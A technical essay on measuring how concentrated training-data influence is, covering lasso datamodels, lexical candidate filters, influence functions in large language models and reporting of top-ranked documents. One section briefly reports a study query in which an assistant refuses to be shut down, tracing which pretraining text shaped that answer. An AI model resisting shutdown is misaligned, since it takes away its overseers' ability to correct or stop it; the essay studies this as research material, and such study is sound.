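The total influence that can be missed this way grows with the size of the training set. If n examples have squared effects that add up to Q, their total influence can be as large as √(nQ), when the effects are all equal. The ten strong examples have squared effects adding up to 2.5. Suppose that 50,000 weak examples add only 1% to that, so that Q is 0.025 for the weak examples. Their total influence can be as large as 35, against 5 for the strong examples, or 88% of the whole. The correlation above 0.99 that Ilyas and colleagues report between predicted and actual margins is therefore compatible with a large share of the influence being spread over many weak examples.

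The dense part shows up on atypical subsets. In the example, a model trained on all 1,010 examples has an output of 15, while the L1 fit predicts 9.9. Deleting all the weak examples at once would also expose the dense part. Changing α would too, and it takes less compute, since it needs only enough models to estimate two averages and no regression. Under independent inclusion, the slope of the average output against α equals the sum of all the average effects. Moving α from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the average output from 7.5 to 9.0, but the L1 fit predicts only 7.98. This check measures only the net total, so it would miss a dense part whose positive and negative effects cancel.

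### The Fourier view of a datamodel

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, prove the soft-thresholding result in a more general setting. They treat the model's output, averaged over the randomness of training, as a function of N on-off variables, one per training example. They then break this function into a sum of terms, as a Fourier series does with a signal. Some terms depend on a single example, others on pairs of examples, and so on up to the whole training set. Each term has a coefficient that measures its size.

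The weight of example j in the best unpenalized datamodel is its single-example coefficient f̂ⱼ, rescaled by a constant that depends only on α. It equals the average effect βⱼ. Ridge multiplies every coefficient by one common factor. For the L1 penalty, their formula is

wⱼ = (2/σ) · sign(f̂ⱼ) · max(|f̂ⱼ| − λ/σ, 0), with σ = 2√(α(1−α))

The threshold in this formula applies to the coefficient instead of the weight. Multiplying through by 2/σ turns f̂ⱼ into βⱼ and the threshold into 2λ/σ² = λ/(2α(1−α)), which matches the derivation above.

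Their theorem also shows that the error of the best linear fit is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that involve two or more examples. The error therefore measures how much the examples interact, not how many of them matter. For example, a function with 50,000 equal weights and no interactions has an error of zero.

Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate this error without fitting a datamodel. They train pairs of models on overlapping subsets and measure how the average product of the two outputs changes with the amount of overlap. For almost half of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images they tried, the estimated error was less than a tenth of the average squared output. The average squared output includes the square of the mean output, so dividing by it makes the fit look better for images that the models classify confidently. In the case with 1,010 examples, the mean output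 is 7.5 and the variance is 0.65, so predicting 7.5 for every subset would leave an error of only 1.1% by this measure.

Interactions between documents can also keep influence out of a datamodel's weights before any penalty applies. Suppose forty documents state the same fact, as in the earlier case, and the output is 1 if the subset contains at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Adding one copy changes the output only if the other 39 are absent, so its average effect is (1−α)³⁹. At α = 0.5 that is about two in a trillion, and practically any L1 penalty sets all forty weights to zero. At α = 0.1 it is 1.6%, and the forty weights add up to 0.66. Saunshi and colleagues construct a similar case in which deleting a group changes the output exponentially more than the sum of the individual effects. They also show that the problem disappears in that case if the datamodel predicts the margin, as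 in Ilyas and colleagues' work, instead of the probability.

### Subsets of a fixed size

Linear datamodels don't quite use independent inclusion, although Saunshi and colleagues describe it as precisely the setting. Ilyas and colleagues draw subsets that contain exactly αd of the d training examples, and a footnote in their paper acknowledges the difference. The correlation between any two inclusion indicators is then only −1/(d−1), but it matters a good deal for shares of influence.

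Every subset contains αd examples, so adding a constant c to every weight and subtracting cαd from the intercept leaves the prediction for every subset unchanged. The data therefore determine only the differences between the weights, and the penalty determines where zero is. Among all the shifted versions, a very small L1 penalty selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which puts the median weight at zero. A very small ridge penalty puts the mean weight at zero.

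In the case with 1,010 examples, an L1 penalty close to zero would then give weights of 0.49 to the ten strong examples and 0 to the other 1,000, so the top-10 share would be 100% without any loss of accuracy. Ridge would give about 0.485 and −0.005, and clipping the negative weights would again leave the ten strong examples with 100% of the positive influence. So ridge preserves shares only when examples are included independently.

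This case is extreme because its weak effects are identical. Real effects vary, and a fixed subset size hides only the part of the effect that all training examples share. Researchers computing shares from a datamodel can avoid the problem by including each training example independently, or by training on subsets of several sizes and fitting one datamodel to all the results.

### A limit on the number of non-zero weights

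When there are fewer retrained models than training examples, regression with an L1 penalty (the lasso) needs no more non-zero weights than there are models.

Suppose a best fit has more non-zero weights than there are retrained models. With more weights than predictions to match, we can change several weights together, in fixed proportions, without changing any prediction. As long as no weight crosses zero, the sum of absolute weights changes at a constant rate. That rate must be zero, because otherwise moving the weights in one direction or the other would lower the penalty, and the original fit would not have been the best. So we can keep moving the weights until one reaches zero, which leaves an equally good fit with fewer non-zero weights. Repeating this gives a best fit with no more non-zero weights than retrained models.

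*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that if the predictors most correlated with the residual are linearly independent, the solution is unique and the number of non-zero weights is at most the number of observations or the number of predictors, whichever is smaller. *On the generic uniform uniqueness of the LASSO estimator* (2011) gives the same limit under a slightly different condition. In a datamodel, the observations are the retrained models and the predictors are the training examples.

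The limit doesn't affect the CIFAR-10 datamodels at α = 0.5, which use 300,000 retrained models for 50,000 images. It would affect a language model. Someone who retrained 10,000 small models on subsets of a corpus of 10 million documents would get at most 10,000 non-zero weights, or 0.1% of the corpus, even if every document mattered equally. The finding that 99.9% of documents have no influence would then be a result of how few models were trained.

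The solution may also not be unique. Tibshirani proves that it is unique with probability one when the predictors come from a continuous distribution, which 0/1 indicators do not. In his small example with five observations and ten predictors, two algorithms solved the same problem and returned different solutions, one with four non-zero weights and the other with three. Both solutions made the same predictions and had the same sum of absolute weights. A researcher would have called the fourth variable important or irrelevant depending on the software. He does show that two solutions can never give the same variable opposite signs.

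This problem is most serious when few models are retrained. With ten models, an example can have only 1,024 inclusion patterns, so each of 50,000 examples shares its pattern with about 48 others, and no regression can separate their effects. With hundreds of models, identical patterns practically never occur by chance.

### When λ is tuned for prediction

Below that limit, the number of non-zero weights depends on λ. Ilyas and colleagues choose λ separately for each image. For CIFAR-10 test images, they try 100 values from 0.0001 to 0.01, hold out 50,000 of the retrained models, and keep the λ whose fit best predicts the margins of the held-out models.

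At α = 0.5, with the objective as printed, these values correspond to thresholds between 0.0002 and 0.02. Even the lowest threshold allows a large dense part. If all 50,000 images had effects just under 0.0002, every weight would be zero, yet the effects would add up to a margin of almost 10, enough to make the correct class about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up. This is the largest margin consistent with all-zero weights at that threshold, and the actual total could be smaller.

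When the true weights are sparse, tuning λ for prediction causes the opposite error and selects too many examples. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) analyzes a case in which only one predictor is related to the response and the rest are independent noise. As the data and the number of predictors grow, the λ that predicts best selects the wrong set of predictors with probability approaching 1, because it includes many noise variables. Cross-validation estimates this λ. A larger λ can recover the right set but predicts less accurately. *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* (2023) proves a similar result for a general linear model, using the λ that cross-validation approaches as the sample grows. Datamodels probably have the same problem. Their predictors are randomly drawn inclusion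 indicators, which are not normally distributed as the 2006 paper assumes, but are almost uncorrelated like the predictors in that paper.

The threshold that predicts best lets in some noise, because a threshold high enough to exclude all of it would also shrink the real weights a lot. At the best threshold, the total weight given to noise equals the total weight removed from the real examples.

This example uses sizes like those of the CIFAR-10 study: 50,000 training examples, 300,000 retrained models, α = 0.5, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each model's output. Ten examples have an effect of 0.5 and the rest have none. Each estimated effect has a standard error of 1/√(300,000 × 0.25), or about 0.0037. If the estimates are treated as independent, the threshold that predicts best is about 3.06 standard errors, and about 110 of the examples with no effect pass it. There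 would therefore be about 120 non-zero weights, although only ten examples have an effect. The top-10 share would be almost right, because the examples with no effect hold only about 1% of the positive weight.

If the other 49,990 examples instead have an effect of 0.001 each, their combined influence is about 50, ten times that of the strong examples. Each effect is about a quarter of a standard error, so it is hard to distinguish from noise in the regression. The best threshold falls only to about 2.9 standard errors.

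| | Other examples have no effect | Other examples have an effect of 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True top-10 share | 100% | 9% |
| Non-zero weights in the fit | about 120 | about 260 |
| Top-10 share in the fit | 99% | 95% |

In the second case, the ten strong examples account for a tenth as much of the true influence as in the first, but the tuned lasso still puts almost all of the weight on them. A researcher could not tell the two cases apart from a top-10 share of 95%. The number of non-zero weights differs, but in practice nobody would know to expect 120 from noise alone.

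### The prior that the penalty represents

An L1 penalty has a Bayesian reading, which makes it possible to ask what belief about the weights it expresses. Assume that the output noise is normal with variance s², and that each weight has a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−|w|/b). Finding the most probable set of weights given the data is then the same problem as minimizing the L1 objective, with

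b = 2s²/(mλ)

The L1 penalty, which Ilyas and colleagues call a sparsity prior, corresponds to a Laplace prior on the weights. Taken literally, this prior gives every training example some influence, because a weight drawn from a Laplace distribution is never exactly zero. The influence isn't very concentrated either. The sizes of the weights follow an exponential distribution, under which the top fraction p holds p(1 + ln(1/p)) of the total, so the top 1% of examples have only 5.6% of the influence.

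The lasso gives exact zeros because it reports only the most probable set of weights, and the Laplace prior's density has a sharp peak at zero. Averaging over all plausible weights, with the same prior and data, would give no exact zeros. A fit with many zeros therefore doesn't confirm that the prediction depends on few examples, even for someone who accepts the prior.

Ilyas and colleagues suggest confidence intervals for the weights as future work, partly to decide which training examples are significant. They also suggest a two-stage procedure, in which the lasso selects examples and an ordinary regression refits only their weights. They warn that using the same data for both stages makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable. In the example with ten strong and 1,000 weak effects, refitting would restore the strong weights from 0.48 to 0.5, but the weak weights would stay at zero and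 the top-10 share would still be 100%.

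## Language-model studies with and without a lexical filter

Researchers cannot retrain a large language model thousands of times, so they usually score documents with gradients instead of fitting a datamodel. The candidate pool they choose then strongly affects how concentrated the influence looks.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues tried both filtered and unfiltered candidate pools on four pretrained language models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest network previously studied with influence functions was an image model with 300 million. Each training document was a sequence of 512 tokens. They computed influence only through the multilayer-perceptron layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a transformer's parameters. Many of the queries came from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant whose underlying model was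 larger than any of the four. The scores therefore indicate which pretraining text made such answers possible, and they may not carry over to the assistant.

### Filtered and unfiltered searches for one query

With the lexical filter, each query requires 10,000 training gradients. Grosse and colleagues wrote that the filter "significantly biases the results" and would hide some of the most interesting cases, where a model generalizes between texts that share an idea but few words. For most of their analysis they scanned unfiltered text instead, sharing the gradient computation among many queries. With 200 queries in one pass, scanning 10 million sequences requires 50,000 gradients per query, five times as many as with the filter.

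The paper shows results from both searches for the query in which the assistant refuses to be shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence from the unfiltered scan is a scene from a novel in which a scientist tells a ship's computer that the crew must leave it behind. The paper also shows a passage about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The top sequence from the filtered pool is a comic dialogue between the body parts of someone with chronic illnesses. All three passages are about wanting to survive, so the filter found something relevant, but a researcher who saw only the filtered pool would have called the wrong sequence the most influential.

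Grosse and colleagues also used power laws fitted to the scores to estimate how many random sequences an unfiltered scan would have to cover to find ten that score as high as the filter's top ten. The number varied a lot between queries, but about 5 million was enough for most of them, a rate of two per million.

The share of high-scoring sequences that the filter found depends on the size of the corpus it searched. Where they describe the filter, Grosse and colleagues call this corpus "the training data" and give no size. Only ten sequences in the pool score as high as the filter's tenth-best. At this rate, a corpus of 5 million sequences would hold about ten that score this high, and the filter would have found nearly all of them. A corpus of 1 billion sequences, or 512 billion tokens, would hold about 2,000, and the filter would have kept 0.5% of them. The larger corpus is more plausible,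 because they introduce the filter to avoid computing gradients for all of the pretraining text. In that case most of the top sequences were outside the pool, so the rule that a filter can only raise the top-k share would not apply.

### Concentration in the unfiltered scans

Grosse and colleagues computed the study's main concentration figures from unfiltered scans, so the filter's bias doesn't affect them. The top-1% shares of 12% to 52% come from the 22-billion-parameter model, while the power laws and the eight plotted queries with no score above 1 come from the 52-billion-parameter model.

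Positive and negative scores nearly cancel over a full training set, which is why scores need clipping before computing a share of their total. The classical derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached the minimum of the average loss, where the gradients of all the training documents add up to zero. Each score is a document's gradient multiplied by the same fixed vector, so the scores also add up to zero. Training of real language models stops before the minimum, so their scores add up only approximately to zero.

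Grosse and colleagues warn that discarding the negative scores stops the noise from canceling. Suppose 50,000 of 5 million sequences each raise the log-probability by 0.001, for a total of 50. The other 4.95 million have random scores with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.00005. These typically add up to within about 0.1 of zero, but the positive ones alone add up to 99. The top 1% of sequences then account for 34% of the positive influence, although they produce practically all of the net effect.

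Noise can also make influence look more concentrated than it is. If every score were drawn at random from a normal distribution centered on zero, the top 1% of scores would make up 6.7% of the positive total. With a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, they would make up 9.8%. A query where the top 1% make up 12% is therefore close to what noise alone could produce, while a share of 52% is far above it.

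Grosse and colleagues fitted the power laws to the top 500 scores (the top 0.01%) from scans of more than 5 million sequences. For most queries, the power law fit better than all six other distributions they tried, including the exponential and the Weibull. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the power law, but with 500 points such a test can miss moderate departures from it. The fit covers only a hundredth of the sequences in the top 1%, so it cannot be used to check the top-1% share.

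### Two readings of the exponent

Grosse and colleagues' printed formula for their power laws uses the survival exponent, but their rule for infinite moments applies to the density exponent. They report exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57 for three queries and describe the standard deviation as infinite for all three. With a survival exponent, the variance is infinite only at 2 or below, so by the printed formula all three standard deviations would be finite.

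The density reading is more likely to be right. Grosse and colleagues require the exponent to be greater than 1, which is necessary for a density to have finite total probability, whereas the printed formula requires only a positive exponent. On the density reading, the shutdown query's exponent of 2.28 corresponds to a survival exponent of 1.28. The slope of the survival curve on their log-log plots equals minus the survival exponent, so measuring it would show which reading is correct.

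The choice of survival exponent matters for the claim that no score exceeds 1, because a larger sample from a heavy-tailed distribution typically has a larger maximum. The typical top score is about 63 times higher in a corpus of 1 billion sequences than in a scan of 5 million if the exponent is 1.28, and about 10 times higher if it is 2.28. If the top score in the scan were 0.1, the top score in the whole corpus would typically be about 6 or about 1, respectively. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a fraction of the pretraining text and probably missed sequences more influential than those they show. The power law must also break down at some point, because a completion's log-probability cannot rise above zero.

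Their conclusion that many documents contribute together is safer than the claim about individual scores. A 50-token completion with 2 units of log-probability per token has 100 units in total, so even a sequence with a score of 6 would account for only 6% of the total.

### When a low score does not rule out memorization

Scores can also be low when a model has clearly memorized something. To check that their method could detect memorization, Grosse and colleagues scanned unfiltered text for six queries built on famous passages. The top sequences always contained the passage. For the opening of the Gettysburg Address, the top sequence scored 0.452 in the 52-billion-parameter model. For the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the top sequence scored only 0.009, although it quotes the sentence in full and the 100 most influential sequences all contain nearly the same text.

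Two explanations are plausible. A model that already completes the sentence with near certainty has almost no log-probability left to gain, and when a sentence has many copies, each extra one adds little. So the size of the scores doesn't show whether the model learned its answer from copies of a single sentence or from many unrelated documents.

For ordinary answers from the assistant, Grosse and colleagues argue that the filtered pool is the better place to look for memorization, since a memorized document should share many words with the output even after heavy rewording. They examined many outputs and found no clear case of copying, other than famous quotations and passages chosen to test for it. They also found that no single sequence dominated the influence. Because a lexical filter favors copies, this result is stronger evidence against copying than the same result from a random sample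 of the same size. It does not measure how much of the total influence the top sequences hold.

### What changes with model size

The highest scores are much higher in the small model than in the large one. The table compares sequences that Grosse and colleagues display for the same query. They had first set aside some sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
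| --- | --- | --- |
| Comic account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | 2.570: a post about the band Nickelback, which the query mentions | 0.096: political satire set in Scottish villages |
| Assistant rejects a trade between its helpful and harmless modules | 0.681: a passage with the phrase "a race to the bottom", also in the query | 0.126: a discussion of how to design an AI agent's objectives |
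| Word problem about selling clips | 0.411: a legal dispute over elevator clips | 0.081: a worked example about counting friends |
| How people measure inflation | 0.122: a text that names the Consumer Price Index | 0.055: an economics exam question that names it too |
| Completing a binary search with disguised variable names | 0.149: text that repeats the letters A, B and C | 0.015: a binary search in Java |

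A score of 2.57 means that one more copy of the Nickelback post would make the completion about 13 times as probable, so the finding that no score exceeds 1 doesn't hold at every model size. A lexical filter would probably keep most of the small model's sequences, as it would for the shutdown query, but remove the large model's satire and its piece on designing an agent. It would remove little for the inflation query at either size. Grosse and colleagues note that for simple factual queries, the top 100 sequences often contain the needed information in all the models.

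### Scoring a whole pretraining corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed the filter by scoring everything. They trained models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They then ranked every passage for each of 5,415 factual prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Their method, TrackStar, turns each passage into a short vector in five steps:

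1. Compute the gradient of the passage's loss for all parameters except the token embeddings.
2. Divide each component by its typical size during training, which the optimizer has already recorded, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate.
3. Project the result at random onto 65,536 dimensions, which roughly preserves dot products.
4. Apply a curvature correction that also shrinks about 1,000 directions the queries have in common, such as those produced by the wording of the prompt template.
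5. Scale the vector to unit length.

The score is the dot product of the passage's vector and the query's vector, which equals their cosine similarity. The vectors for C4 take up 87 terabytes but have to be computed only once. Grosse and colleagues instead use compressed query gradients, which require a new pass over the training text for each new set of queries.

Chang and colleagues evaluate the rankings in two ways. They check whether the top passages state the fact, using the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first passage that does. They also measure the passages' effect on the model, using what they call the tail-patch test. Starting from the fully trained model, they take one training step on a single retrieved passage, with the same settings as in pretraining, and record how much the probability of the correct answer changes. They repeat this for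 each of the top ten passages and average over passages and queries.

| Ranking method | Wikipedia sentences: reciprocal rank | Wikipedia sentences: tail-patch gain | C4: reciprocal rank | C4: tail-patch gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 points | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.620 | 0.31 points | 0.636 | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 points | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

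In a collection of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, BM25 is much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar finds change the model's predictions more than twice as much. Sentences marked as stating the fact raised the probability of the answer by 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved. A filter that keeps only documents stating the answer will therefore miss many of the documents that would change the answer's probability most.

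The tail-patch test gives TrackStar some advantage, because TrackStar's score and the test both describe what happens near the final parameters, while BM25 doesn't use the model. The test also measures the gain from one more exposure to a passage at the end of training, which may be small if the model learned the fact from that passage early on. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why, for the most common facts, fewer of the top passages state the fact. But TrackStar's advantage doesn't explain why so many passages that never state the fact raise the fact's probability.

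They also ranked C4 by gradient product without the curvature correction in step 4 or the scaling in step 5. Long, irrelevant passages ranked highest because their gradients are large. Training on those passages raised the probability of the answer by only 0.04 points. A few such outliers could give a raw gradient ranking a very high top-k share while hardly affecting the answer, so a high share does not necessarily mean that a few passages have most of the influence.

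Chang and colleagues report no share of total influence, but their results for different numbers of passages give some idea of how quickly the measured effects decline. On the Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's first passage raises the probability by an average of 1.90 points. The average gain per passage is 1.40 over the top three, 1.18 over the top five and 0.90 over the top ten, which makes the summed gains 4.20, 5.90 and 9.00. The first passage therefore accounts for 21% of the top ten's summed gain, and the top five for 66%. Passages six to ten still average 0.62 points, so the gains probably continue well beyond the tenth. These gains come from separate training steps, and the gain from training on all ten together could be larger or smaller than their sum.

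### Which of these passages a filter would lose

BM25's top ten is a much stricter selection than a pool of 10,000 candidates, which would include some of the passages TrackStar favors. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten state the fact, and another 40% match at least part of one entity's name. The remaining fifth do neither and are the most likely to be left out of the pool.

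Some partial matches would survive a lexical filter much better than others. For the prompt about where the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated, the top passage is a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. If the word "orchestra" appears in one C4 passage in a thousand, 365,000 passages match it, and those that also mention Munich or a symphony rank higher. For the prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage is about a different man named Alemayehu, a name rare enough to get the passage into the pool. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after:", the top passage says that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. It repeats the prompt's wording, but only in common words.

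For very common facts, the problem is the size of the candidate pool. Some entity pairs in the study appear together in 100,000 to 1 million passages. A pool of 10,000 can hold at most a tenth of these passages, and at the upper end only a hundredth, so the filter discards nearly all of them. The top-k share then rises because the denominator leaves them out. Paraphrase does not cause this loss, and a better measure of word overlap would not fix it, because the discarded passages already contain both names.

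Chang and colleagues found that as models grow and train on more text, the passages that TrackStar ranks highest state the queried fact more often. This seems to conflict with the finding by Grosse and colleagues that influential sequences become more abstract in larger models, but the two studies used different kinds of queries. For a factual question, a more capable model may rely more on passages that state the answer, which a lexical filter usually finds. A request to play a role or weigh a proposal may share few words with the passages relevant to it. As models grow, a lexical filter may therefore miss fewer influential passages for factual queries and more for role-play, so comparisons of concentration across model sizes need separate figures for each kind of query.

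### Random samples and constructed candidate sets

Chang and colleagues group Grosse and colleagues with Ruis and colleagues (2024), *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, as studies that searched a heavily subsampled corpus to explain fewer than 100 model outputs. A 1% sample keeps only about 1% of the most influential documents, far fewer than a good filter keeps. But it drops every kind of document at the same rate, so its top-percent share is still a reasonable, if slightly low, estimate of the true share.

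In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues built much smaller candidate sets, with about 300 distractors per query according to Chang and colleagues. Park and colleagues, who introduced the gradient method TRAK in 2023, used sets of the same size. When Chang and colleagues reproduced TRAK in this setting, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. The score fell to 0.001 when they ran TRAK against all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

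Suppose 0.5% of wrong sentences outscore the correct one. Among 300 distractors, an average of 1.5 rank above it, so its average rank is 2.5, which corresponds to a reciprocal rank of 0.4. Among 19.6 million, about 98,000 rank above it. The larger pool lowers the correct sentence's rank even though the method is equally accurate. Chang and colleagues trace most of TRAK's errors to the way it computes gradients for language models and to its lack of unit scaling.

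The top-k share also has a higher minimum in a small constructed set. If all 300 distractors had the same positive score, any ten would hold 3.3% of the influence, while ten equally scored sentences in the full Wikipedia collection would hold about 0.00005%. A top-10 share from a constructed set therefore doesn't show how concentrated influence is in the full corpus, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

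### How far rankings from different methods agree

A low-compute filter is safe only if its ranking agrees with that of the method it replaces. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares twelve methods that use word overlap, text embeddings, the model's internal activations or gradients. The researchers fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods' rankings on 1,000 random documents.

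Methods that use different kinds of information agreed little across their full rankings, even on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. In an easier test, the researchers took random pairs of documents and measured how often one method's scores predicted which of the two another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. The only pairings of different kinds to exceed 65% were between word overlap and text embeddings, so word overlap predicted gradient rankings correctly at most 65% of the time.

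Even that figure may overstate how well word overlap works as a filter. The researchers fit a small regression for each query, and its weight can be negative, so a method that always ranked pairs in reverse order would get a perfect result despite being the worst possible filter. Their version of BM25 is also unusual because it represents each document by its BM25 scores against the whole collection instead of matching the query's words directly.

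A rough calculation converts the 65% agreement into the share of influential sequences a filter would keep. If the two scores, once put on a normal scale, follow a joint normal distribution, the share of pairs they order the same way is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is their correlation, so 65% gives a correlation of 0.45. In a corpus of 1 billion sequences, a pool of the top 10,000 by word overlap would then contain about 1% of the 2,000 most influential sequences. That is close to the 0.5% that the scan estimate of Grosse and colleagues implies for a corpus of that size. The match may be partly luck, since agreement on random pairs is weak evidence of agreement at the extreme top.

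To see why methods disagree, the researchers also picked the document in each dataset on which two methods agreed most and compared its five nearest neighbors under each method. BM25 and plain gradients shared one of the five neighbors on the fact-tracing data, one on the coding data and two on the math data. BM25 often seemed to match instructions and persona descriptions that recur across the training examples, while gradients and embeddings more often grouped examples with a similar structure or style of answer. In a fine-tuning set full of templates, a lexical filter can fill its pool with documents that have little in common besides the template.

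The reference ranking is uncertain too. Gradient methods with and without a curvature correction barely agreed in their full rankings, even though one could predict the other's ordering of pairs well. The choice of layers also matters. When Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the lower or upper third of the network, the top sequences shared words with the query. Through the middle third, the top sequences were usually related by theme. For example, the top middle-layer sequence for the inflation query discusses economic indicators but never names the Consumer Price Index. A researcher who computes gradients only for the final layers, as many earlier studies did, is therefore likely to underestimate how much a lexical filter loses.

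*On Representational and Functional Alignment* recommends filtering candidates with the same kind of method that will score them. For influence functions, that means a gradient method that takes little compute, or a model trained to imitate one.

### Learned rankers

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small text encoder to reproduce a language model's gradient rankings. The method computes gradients for a limited set of documents and queries, using only the small matrices that LoRA adds, and takes the cosine between each document's gradient and each query's. The encoder learns to map texts to vectors whose cosines follow the same order. One part of its training loss rewards correlation over the whole batch, and another gives extra weight to the most influential documents. Since most documents have little influence on any query, the method also fills part of each batch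 with highly influential ones.

Kachler and colleagues tested the encoder on two tasks with known answers. In the first, 66 toxic examples are hidden in a pool of 10,000, and the score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.007 for a random ranking. In the second, each method searches 5,473 documents for those that express a given fact, and the score is the fraction of those matching documents that appear in its top 50.

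| Method | Toxic examples: area under curve | Facts: found in top 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.292 | 34.9% |
| Same encoder before training | 0.544 | 27.9% |
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 46.0% |
| LESS, a gradient method | 0.659 | 49.9% |
| DataInf, a gradient method with an approximate curvature correction | 0.152 | 47.2% |

BM25, which scores word overlap, is worse at finding toxic examples than every other method except DataInf, probably because harmful requests can share a purpose without sharing vocabulary. DataInf uses gradients, so its result shows that gradient-based methods don't always rank examples better than word overlap does.

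Kachler and colleagues score documents with the encoder alone, without a second method that takes more compute, though they suggest using the encoder to index large pools for retrieval. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the encoder processed 10,000 documents in about 126 seconds, compared with 1,373 seconds for the fastest gradient method in the test. At those speeds, one machine would take about 53 days to score 365 million documents of similar length with the encoder and 580 days with gradients, excluding the encoder's few minutes of setup. With 50 machines, the encoder could score a corpus the size of C4 in about a day without a lexical filter.

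The encoder can help choose which documents to score, but its scores shouldn't be added up into a share. It is trained to get their relative order and spacing right, so their sizes don't correspond to changes in log-probability. It also imitates a simplified target that omits the curvature correction. Kachler and colleagues report that its performance drops significantly on data unlike its training data, which is a serious limitation for a pretraining corpus that mixes many kinds of text. Anyone can check why BM25 missed a document by comparing words, but finding what a learned ranker missed would require auditing the documents it rejected.

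## Reports that keep only the top-ranked documents

A list of top-ranked documents doesn't show how much influence the rest have, but no omitted document can score higher than the lowest score on the list.

### How much influence the unlisted documents could hold

Suppose a paper lists the top k of N scored documents and the lowest listed score is s. Every unlisted document scores s or less, and negative scores count as zero, so

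0 ≤ unlisted positive influence ≤ (N − k) × s

The unlisted total is zero if no unlisted document has a positive score, and it reaches the upper limit if every unlisted document ties with the last one on the list. With k = 100 listed documents, a lowest listed score of s = 0.01 and 5 million scored documents, the upper limit is 4,999,900 × 0.01, or about 50,000. If the listed scores add up to 3, the top-100 share could be anything from 0.006% to 100%.

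Less extreme assumptions about the unlisted documents can also give very different shares for the same printed list. If the unlisted documents have an average positive score of 0.000001, those scores total 5 and the top-100 share is 38%. If the average is 0.0001, they total 500 and the share is 0.6%.

Three more numbers would settle the matter:

- The total positive score is the missing denominator of the top-k share.
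- The number of documents scored turns k into a percentage. Here the top 100 are 0.002% of the scan. Without this number, the unlisted influence has no upper limit at all.
- The total negative score shows how much of the positive influence other documents cancel. If the positive total is 60 and the negative total is −58, the net effect of all the scored documents is 2, which is less than the 3 that the top 100 hold by themselves.

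If the researchers filtered the corpus first, these totals describe only the candidate pool.

Reports can also print the scores at a few lower ranks, which helps readers estimate how much influence the unlisted documents have. Suppose the scores at ranks 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million are 0.00215, 0.00046, 0.0001 and 0.000022, roughly as under a power law with a survival exponent of 1.5. Each score is an upper bound for the documents ranked below it and a lower bound for those ranked above it. Summing these bounds gives a total unlisted influence between about 35 and 250. The top 100 scores would add up to about 2.5 under the same power law, so their share of the total is between 1% and 7%.

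A program can compute the positive and negative totals during the scan without saving individual scores, though saving them all need not take much space. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, scored 5 million documents for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. At four bytes per score, one model's scores take 1.6 gigabytes.

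The results from Ruis and colleagues also show why high scores are a poor guide to the share of total influence that the top documents hold. They divide each score by the amount of information in the answer to make long and short answers comparable. On this scale, documents usually had less influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. But for the larger model, the top documents held a larger share of the total positive influence on reasoning questions. Someone comparing only the highest scores would probably have guessed the opposite. They warn that noise may explain the difference in shares, since the top document for the reasoning question with the steepest power law is unrelated to the prompt.

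### Documents that researchers leave off the list

Grosse and colleagues also found top-ranked sequences that seemed irrelevant, often ones whose influence fell on very few tokens. They therefore split each sequence's influence into one part per token, aₜ, and computed

√(Σ aₜ²) / Σ |aₜ|

If the influence falls equally on m tokens, this ratio is 1/√m, which is 1 for one token, 0.71 for two, 0.58 for three and 0.04 for all 512. They mark a sequence as spurious when the ratio is above 2/3 and, unless otherwise noted, display the highest-ranked sequence not marked as spurious.

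They write that it "remains to be determined" whether the sparse sequences come from an error in the algorithm or are a genuine pattern. They also give a reason to be careful about reading influence token by token. If a model's attention gathers information from a whole passage into one token, such as a punctuation mark, the influence may fall on that token even though the rest of the passage matters. The rule could therefore exclude some sequences that affect the output.

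The displayed sequences are therefore not always the highest-scoring ones. For the word problem about selling clips, Grosse and colleagues show a legal dispute over elevator clips that ranks after five sequences they skipped because those only repeated tokens such as "add". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they show the second-ranked sequence for that problem and the third-ranked one for the binary search. They do publish summaries of the full top lists for several queries, with the sparse sequences marked.

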